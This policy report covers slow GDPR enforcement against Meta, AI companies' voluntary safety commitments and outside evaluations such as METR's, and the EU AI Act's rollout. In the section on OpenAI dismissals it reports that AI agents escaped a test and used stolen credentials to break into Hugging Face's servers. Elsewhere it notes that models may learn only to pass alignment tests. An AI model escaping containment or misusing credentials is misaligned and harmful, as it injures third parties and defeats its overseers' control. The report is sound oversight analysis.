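In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, an Austrian law student, Max Schrems, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States. The regulator rejected the complaint as "frivolous", according to noyb (2023), the campaign group Schrems later founded. Schrems went to court, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the agreement that had allowed such transfers. The European Commission negotiated a replacement, which the court struck down in 2020 (Fortune, 2023). The second ruling also undermined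 Facebook's fallback, standard contract terms in which the recipient promises to protect the data.

The Irish regulator opened an inquiry in August 2020, but Ireland's High Court halted it until May 2021 while related lawsuits continued. In July 2022 the regulator sent the other authorities a draft decision that the transfers were unlawful and should stop. It did not propose a fine.

All the authorities agreed that Meta, Facebook's owner, had broken the law. The Irish regulator thought that anything beyond suspending the data transfers would be disproportionate, but four of the 47 authorities also wanted a fine, and two of those four wanted Meta to deal with the data it had already sent (Data Protection Commission, 2023). On 13 April 2023 the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish regulator and told it to start its calculation of the fine at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum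 (European Data Protection Board, *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook*, 2023). The final decision, on 12 May, required Meta to pay €1.2 billion, stop further transfers within five months and stop unlawfully storing the old data in the United States within six. The fine was the largest ever under the GDPR, although Schrems pointed out that the maximum was more than €4 billion.

The Irish position had some merit, because an order to stop a profitable activity can cost a company more than a fine, as in the example of a month's halt to sales. But this order allowed Meta to continue its transfers until 12 October 2023, and Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, expected a new EU–US agreement before then. The EU approved one in July, which gave Meta a new legal basis for the transfers and left the fine that the Irish regulator had opposed as the main penalty.

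Meta still had not paid the fine by April 2026. It had asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision, but that court had already refused to hear a similar challenge from WhatsApp, which Meta also owns. The court held that WhatsApp could challenge only the final Irish decision, in an Irish court. In February 2026 the Court of Justice disagreed and sent the WhatsApp case back (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026). Healy and Hunt (2026), in *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions*, expect Meta's case to go ahead as a result. Almost three years after the fine, the courts had not yet decided whether Meta's challenge had merit.

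### Backlogs and budgets

*Europe's enforcement paralysis*, a 2021 ICCL report, found similar delays across Irish enforcement, with 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland unresolved. Ireland was leading 164 of these cases and had sent out only four draft decisions in three years, according to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*. Spain's authority produced ten times as many drafts on a smaller budget.

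The Irish regulator replied in March 2022 that much of the criticism relied on incomplete information. It had received 1,150 cross-border complaints and concluded 65% of them by the end of 2021, according to Covington's *Irish DPC Reports on Cross-Border Activity and Resources* (2022). But 86% of the concluded complaints ended in an "amicable resolution". In an ICCL letter, *Annual report and remarks on the occasion of its launch*, Herrick (2022) had already objected that the regulator did not explain what it meant by "concluded".

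Both figures can be right, because they count different things. Suppose a company ignores a user's request for a copy of their data. If the regulator persuades the company to send the copy, the user is probably satisfied and the complaint is over. But nobody has decided whether the company is ignoring thousands of other requests. This matters because a few organisations account for most of the complaints. The Data Protection Commission's *One-Stop-Shop Cross-Border Complaints Statistics Report to September 2023* (2023) attributes 87% of the cross-border complaints the Commission handled as lead regulator to ten organisations.

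When the Irish regulator did reach a decision, its counterparts often thought it too lenient. ICCL's *5 years* (2023) found that the Board had overruled 67% of the Irish regulator's decisions in EU-wide investigations and demanded tougher action. Ryan's original figure was 75%, which the ICCL corrected after the Board reclassified a single decision. The figure changed that much because Ireland had completed so few decisions, only eight on Ryan's original count. Even so, the Board had overruled only one other country in this way, and only once.

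A lack of money does not seem to be the main reason enforcement is slow. The combined budget of Europe's data protection authorities doubled between 2016 and 2022, to €337.6 million, and Ireland's grew from about €5 million to €23 million, the fifth largest in Europe. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained of underfunding in 2021, but by 2023 it no longer thought this was the primary cause. That conclusion may be a little hasty, since Ireland's authority has to use its €23 million to oversee several of the world's richest companies as well as Irish banks, councils and hospitals.

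The European Commission is supposed to make sure that member states apply EU law, and the ICCL has urged it to take legal action against Ireland. The European Commission (2022) answered a complaint about its monitoring by saying it had sent the authorities a questionnaire in 2020 and had asked the Irish regulator about its large inquiries. Ryan called the Commission "acquiescent".

The backlog has shrunk but not disappeared. In March 2026, 111 complaints from 2018 to 2020 were still open, according to The Irish Times' *Hundreds of DPC complaints still unresolved* (2026). The regulator said about 2.5% of complaints from before 2024 remained, mostly because they awaited an inquiry or a court. One man complained in 2018 that Facebook would not give him his data from an internal database. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026) reports that in May 2026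 his case had only reached a preliminary draft decision, with a possible fine of up to €430 million, and that Meta had just lost a court challenge to that draft. The regulator also received more new cross-border complaints in 2025 (315) than it concluded (208), according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

### Who pays the fines

By 20 April 2026 the Irish regulator had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* lists every one of them, which makes it possible to see who had paid:

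| | Fined | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | €4,035 million | €17.5 million | 0.4% |
| Everyone else | €3.3 million | €2.6 million | 80% |

A charity paid its €1,500 fine and a credit union paid its €5,000 fine. Among the technology companies, only Twitter and Meta had paid anything, and Meta had paid only one fine, of €17 million. In Ireland, a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and the regulator cannot collect while an appeal is pending. The regulator considers none of the fines uncollectable, so the 0.5% collected so far reflects delay and may eventually rise a great deal.

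But a company can profit from appealing a fine even if it is certain to lose, because the appeal delays payment. If no interest is added to the fine, putting off a €1.2 billion payment for three years is worth about €160 million at an interest rate of 5%. The company would gain unless its legal costs came close to that amount, and noyb puts the cost of the whole decade of proceedings over Meta's transfers at more than €10 million.

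### The 2025 deadlines

The EU has tried to speed up the regulators with a new regulation on procedure, which came into force on 1 January 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. Authorities will have 12 months for simple cases and 15 for complex ones, but only in cases opened after 2 April 2027, as Mondaq's *Looking Forward to GDPR Enforcement* explains. They can extend the longer deadline once, by up to 12 months. Lead authorities must also send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that they can raise disagreements before the draft decision.

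These deadlines would have done little for Schrems. Once the High Court let the Irish inquiry resume, it took two years, less than the 27 months now allowed for a complex case. Litigation took up most of the other years, and the deadlines do not shorten it. noyb blames the regulator for much of that litigation too, because Schrems had to sue it before it would act. The deadlines may help more with complaints that wait for years without going to court.

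Meanwhile, the Commission has proposed simplifying the GDPR, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some companies could therefore pay fines under rules that the EU has since relaxed.

### What the GDPR cost app developers

The law burdened small companies even though it was enforced slowly against large ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

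Many apps have hardly any users, so losing a third of them might not matter much. Janssen and colleagues were more worried about the apps that developers never launched. Suppose developers plan a thousand apps, and one in a hundred would become popular. If developers could tell which ones would succeed, they would give up only failures and still produce ten popular apps. If nobody can tell, launching half as many apps would produce only five popular ones. Janssen and colleagues used a model of the app market that allows for this unpredictability, and estimated that in the long run the GDPR would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

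The GDPR probably caused much of the fall, given the timing. But the law applied to any app with European users, wherever its developer was, so the study had no unaffected group of similar apps for comparison. If Google tightened its own rules at about the same time, for example, the effect of that change would be hard to separate from the law's. The long-run estimate also depends on the model. And the study did not put a value on privacy. It counts an app as a loss even if the app was withdrawn because its data collection could not be justified, though legislators may have wanted such apps removed. Peltzman's study of medicines similarly left out safety.

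Even with these reservations, the study suggests that the law was already driving developers out in 2018, almost two years before the Irish regulator imposed its first fine. A large company could keep operating and argue in court, while a developer with a few thousand users might reasonably decide that the app was not worth the cost of a lawyer.

### America's "regulatory debt"

The United States avoided these costs by not passing a general federal privacy law. It has narrower laws on subjects such as health and credit records, but in November 2026 *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) still listed comprehensive privacy legislation as a priority for Congress.

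Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that this omission now makes AI harder to govern. They adapt the term from software, where "technical debt" means the shortcuts programmers take to finish on time, which make each later change harder until the programmers have to stop and rebuild. A government builds up regulatory debt when it handles new technologies with laws written for other purposes. Companies train AI models on data from websites, social media and data brokers, and people reach those models through search engines and app stores. Congress never properly regulated these markets, so a law that covered only a few frontier developers would leave the markets' problems in place.

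Ramzanali and Lenhart see the same habit in the US government's first attempts to control AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant for foreign trade, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart would rather have Congress create one expert agency responsible for safety testing, competition and data protection. Ramzanali says in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026) that the United States should have passed a privacy law at least a decade ago.

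Dickinson and Frazier, who expect courts to extend existing law to AI, would presumably see less of a problem. Ramzanali and Lenhart use the word "debt" for something close to what Dickinson and Frazier consider a sensible use of old law. They disagree partly about whether old laws fit. Defamation law may apply quite easily to a chatbot's false statement, but it doesn't help someone whose personal data a company used for training without permission.

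European experience gives the debt argument some support, because the Irish regulator already supervises the use of personal data to train generative AI and did not have to wait for an AI law to do so. But a privacy law solves only part of the problem if the regulator takes ten years to reach a decision. An American agency could face similar delays, since it would regulate many of the same companies, with the same lawyers and reasons to appeal.

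### The four dates

| | GDPR | Meta's transfers to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Risk publicly known | By 2010, when the European Commission set out plans to revise its 1995 rules | 2013 |
| Rule proposed | January 2012 | Before 2013: the 1995 rules already restricted transfers |
| Rule binding | May 2018 | Before 2013, and under the GDPR from May 2018 |
| First enforced | By January 2019, when France fined Google | May 2023, with the fine still unpaid in April 2026 |

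The GDPR appears to have been enforced fairly quickly because its dates mark the first time any authority enforced it against anyone. Schrems waited ten years for a decision, even though a binding rule supported his case from the start.

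## AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

Max Schrems waited ten years for a decision even though a binding law supported his case. For most of the time since 2023, people worried about severe risks from frontier AI have had no such law and could rely only on public promises by the companies that build it. Companies have kept some of these promises even when this put them at a real disadvantage, and have rewritten others as competition grew.

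### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would test their models before release, partly by having outsiders try to elicit harmful behavior, and share information about risks with governments and one another. They would protect unreleased models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

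The companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, so it did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

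Anthropic had already published such a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. For example, if tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to wait for stronger protection against misuse and theft before going further.

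### How many promises companies could show they had kept

The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

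The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13%. Some promises left much more evidence than others:

| Promise | Companies with adequate public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
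| Test for all the risks the commitments list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

A company scored zero if the researchers found no adequate evidence, even if it had kept the promise privately. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so the scores measure public evidence and may understate what companies did. Still, commercial interest may have influenced what they disclosed, since every company described its models' abilities, which also helps to sell them.

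The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right, because none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds, which limits the average to 20.8%.) A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security, and some of the eleven hardly develop models of their own. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the eight companies that scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, because such rewards are unlikely to work unless outsiders know about them.

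Other scores were generous. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is misleading because half the companies made no models that produce either and passed automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues blame the commitments' vague wording for many of these problems. They propose that companies report what they have done to keep a promise, perhaps six months after making it.

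The study also does not show whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done anyway.

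### Safeguards that depend on competitors

A safety promise can become harder to keep when a rival has not made the same one. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger for everyone, and that its own safeguards would then prevent less harm. The company said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also ensure that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

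OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, since one model's refusal to help with a cyberattack prevents less harm if anyone can already get that help from another. But the clause makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on the least careful company in the industry. If each of five rivals independently had a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them would do so. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met its own conditions.

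Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, had implied that it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. According to Firstpost, it also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

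The revision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments could be relied on, because if Anthropic would not bind itself, they saw no reason to expect other companies to.

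Anthropic instead offered mostly disclosure. Under the new policy, it publishes a roadmap for its safety work and regular Risk Reports, with provision for outside review. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It has also kept revising its rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons.

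Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the February revision by arguing that the company needed flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). In 2023 nobody knew what the models of 2026 would be like, and a rigid promise could have required the wrong precautions. A rigid statute could do the same, but a company would have to persuade a legislature to change it, whereas Anthropic could change its policy by itself.

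### What outside evaluators found

The Risk Reports gave outsiders something to check. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, reviewed this claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

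They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their agreement is therefore reassuring only while limited capability protects people, and METR's measurements show capability growing very quickly.

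Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to a more demanding arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, the company announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company gave up the right to veto what they published. Anthropic could still require them to remove some sensitive information, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

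The team published its first results on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models had been low in mid-July, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A second opinion was useful because Anthropic had both set that threshold and been responsible for deciding whether its models had reached it.

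Readers could not check much of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a plausible safety reason, but it would also be a good commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell how much each counted. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say that it had relied on redacted evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, which is probably better than trusting Anthropic's.

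Even with complete access, evaluators might not be able to determine whether an AI system is safe. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have only taught their models to do well on those tests. Financial auditors can apply accounting standards shared across their profession, whereas METR has to work out what counts as adequate evidence during the audit.

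Anthropic is one of several companies that have given METR access. OpenAI, Google and Meta also took part in a pilot assessment in February and March 2026 and gave METR access to internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI later parted ways with three of its researchers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

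The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

The researchers dispute this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of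 its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made employees less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the material that the researchers shared. A company needs to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, because those who are unsure what the rules allow have a reason to say less. At Boeing, too, the FAA never heard about some of the concerns that the company's own representatives had raised.

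### Whether promises need penalties

Karpf pointed out that embedded evaluators lack the government penalties that make bank supervision work. He also cited SE Gyges, who considers METR too small, not meaningfully independent, and without any authority that Anthropic could not take away. The new arrangement does not solve the problem of authority. If METR had found that the risk was high, it could have told the public but not stopped Anthropic from training or selling a model. The FAA, by contrast, had the power to ground the 737 MAX, though it was slow to do so.

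Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that the commitments produced the tests and documents that laws later required. Anthropic published its framework in 2023, other companies promised theirs at Seoul in 2024, and California required such frameworks by law in 2025. Legislators would have found it harder to require a document that no company had written. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic played a key role in California's law and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

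Amodei (2026) also explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how good practice might spread without a law. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, and it applies best to practices that job candidates know and care about, which may not include the security of model weights.

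Companies have also sometimes restrained themselves at a cost. Amodei lists strong safeguards against biological misuse and a refusal to sell to companies based in China among the choices that lost Anthropic money. Cotra notes that after the incidents of summer 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, though no law required them to. Karpf's objection therefore seems too strong if it means that companies never act without a threat. It is more convincing when restraint is very expensive, as Anthropic expected a pause to be.

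The reply also shows how voluntary practice can help a legislature, but not that it can replace one. Once a law attaches penalties to a company's written promises, the company has a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. He says the framework contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defends this document, too, as necessary for flexibility.

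In the autumn of 2026, companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace of development. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time. The most concrete step was the arrangement with METR. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

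In the same essay, Amodei makes a new and much looser promise to pause. He believes that AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 policy tied a pause to tests and safeguards that outsiders could at least read about.

### The four dates

| | White House commitments | Anthropic's commitment to pause |
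|---|---|---|
| Risk publicly known | July 2023 at the latest, when the commitments listed the main dangers | The same |
| Rule proposed | July 2023 | September 2023 |
| Rule binding | Never, though later laws cover some of the same ground | Never; Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 |
| First enforced | Never | Never |

A voluntary promise can take effect the day a company makes it, because nobody has to pass a law or write detailed rules first, but it can end just as quickly. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted 29 months, less than half the time the GDPR took to go from proposal to binding law.

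## The European Union's AI Act: overtaken while being written, then partly delayed

The European Union's AI Act gives companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU duties they cannot simply drop, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause without anyone's permission. These duties were not in the original proposal. Legislators added them during more than three years of negotiation, and in 2026 they postponed another large part of the Act six days before it was due to apply.

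### A proposal built around uses

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed regulating AI according to how it is used. The proposal would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and impose strict duties on a list of "high-risk" ones. Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses. Companies selling high-risk systems would have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most other AI would face light duties or none.

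Whether a system was high-risk depended mainly on the purpose its maker intended. That purpose is obvious for a program that ranks job applicants, but not for a model that can also write poems and find bugs in software. The model's developer might have had no duties, while a small firm that built a hiring tool on the model would have been responsible for flaws the firm could not inspect.

EU governments were already discussing this gap when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later they agreed on a position that would have applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI, but left the details to the Commission. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the developers of such models.

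### France, Germany and Italy object

Those duties nearly failed in the final negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing them with "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply a model rather than in the model itself, and they feared that strict rules would hold back Europe's own developers. Mistral, a French AI company founded that April, lobbied for the same approach. Its advisers included Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022.

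The three governments were right that imposing duties on a model itself also burdens its harmless uses. But some dangers arise before anyone puts the model to use. Somebody may steal it, or it may escape from a test environment, and a firm that later builds a hiring tool on it can't prevent either. The governments' worry about competition was also only partly justified. American companies would have to follow the same rules to sell in Europe, though small developers would find the fixed costs harder to bear.

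In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a compromise that would require every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Only developers of the most powerful models would have safety duties. In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which weakened the case for protecting Mistral as an independent European rival to the American companies.

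The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Its bans on certain AI practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Developers whose models were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

### Which models carry safety duties

The safety duties cover models with "systemic risk", meaning that they are capable enough to do serious harm across the EU market. Under the Act, a model presumably belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter (a number the model learns) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text would need

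6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP,

which puts it just over the line.

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the category or change the threshold without a new law. These powers matter because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of training. The powers partly answer Dickinson and Frazier's complaint that thresholds soon catch the wrong models, but the Commission still has to notice when the threshold is out of date.

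The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and then assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

### The Code of Practice

These duties are too general for an engineer to follow, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it that summer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

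*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the Code measure by measure. A signatory writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It then identifies each model's systemic risks, works out how each risk might cause harm, runs state-of-the-art tests and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also gives independent evaluators free access to the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must hold the model back or withdraw it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

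This resembles what companies promised voluntarily at Seoul in 2024 and has the same weakness, because each company still sets its own criteria for what counts as acceptable. But the regulator can now see the whole framework and ask questions about it, whereas the public could see only what companies chose to publish. The Code also makes incident reporting more specific, for example by giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

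### What the AI Office can do

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a company cannot choose its regulator by choosing where to put its European head office, as it can to some extent under the GDPR. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the four articles of the Act that set out the Commission's powers. The AI Office can demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), order a company to correct a problem or take a model off the market (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

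Article 101 caps fines for model developers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some summaries wrongly give 7%, which is the cap for prohibited uses such as social scoring. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, including start-ups with hardly any revenue.

If one model in the EU earned a quarter of the hypothetical company's $50 billion annual revenue, an order to withdraw that model would cost the company as much as the maximum fine in about six weeks. Both powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). During that year the duties were binding, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them.

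### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2025, a month before the duties on AI models began to apply, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause much of the Act for two years. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal dated 19 November, included part of what they had asked for. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The governments gave final approval on 29 June, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, and the changes took effect on 27 July.

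| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 |
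| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | None | December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once technical standards were ready, and no later than the new dates in the table. Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates, so a further delay to the standards will not automatically delay the law again.

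The opening paragraphs of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give the official reasons for the delay. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that show companies how to comply, and national governments were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise those companies. Legislators concluded that compliance had become more burdensome than they expected. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* adds that Parliament wanted to prevent legal uncertainty.

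Civil society groups, including the digital rights network EDRi, attacked the wider package that included the delay as a rollback of digital rights. The Act's protections for people whom automated systems wrongly reject for jobs or loans will start 16 months later than planned, though existing law on discrimination and personal data still applies. The delay also rewards companies that did nothing to prepare. Firms that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 could not be certain of the delay until the last week of July.

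The official reasons for the delay are valid but incomplete. Companies cannot reliably meet requirements that are still being specified, and a country cannot check compliance before it has an authority to do so. But the governments caused part of the problem themselves. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national authority would be its contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. Governments that had missed this deadline then voted to extend the deadlines for others.

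The EU took more than three years to turn the original proposal into law and about eight months to postpone part of it, though amending a few dates is much easier than writing a law. The new ban, which applied within seven months of the May deal, suggests that legislators can also act quickly to make a rule stricter, at least when the harm is obvious and few respectable companies want to defend it.

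The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. The office now supervises applications as well as models when the same corporate group makes both, except in some areas left to national authorities. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a national authority asks the office to act against one of these systems, the office has four months to say whether it will. The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but left the number of staff to later budgets.

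### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office began with few people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The American aviation regulator had a similar number, 45, overseeing one company, Boeing, whereas the AI Office's unit has to understand the models of every frontier developer that sells in Europe.

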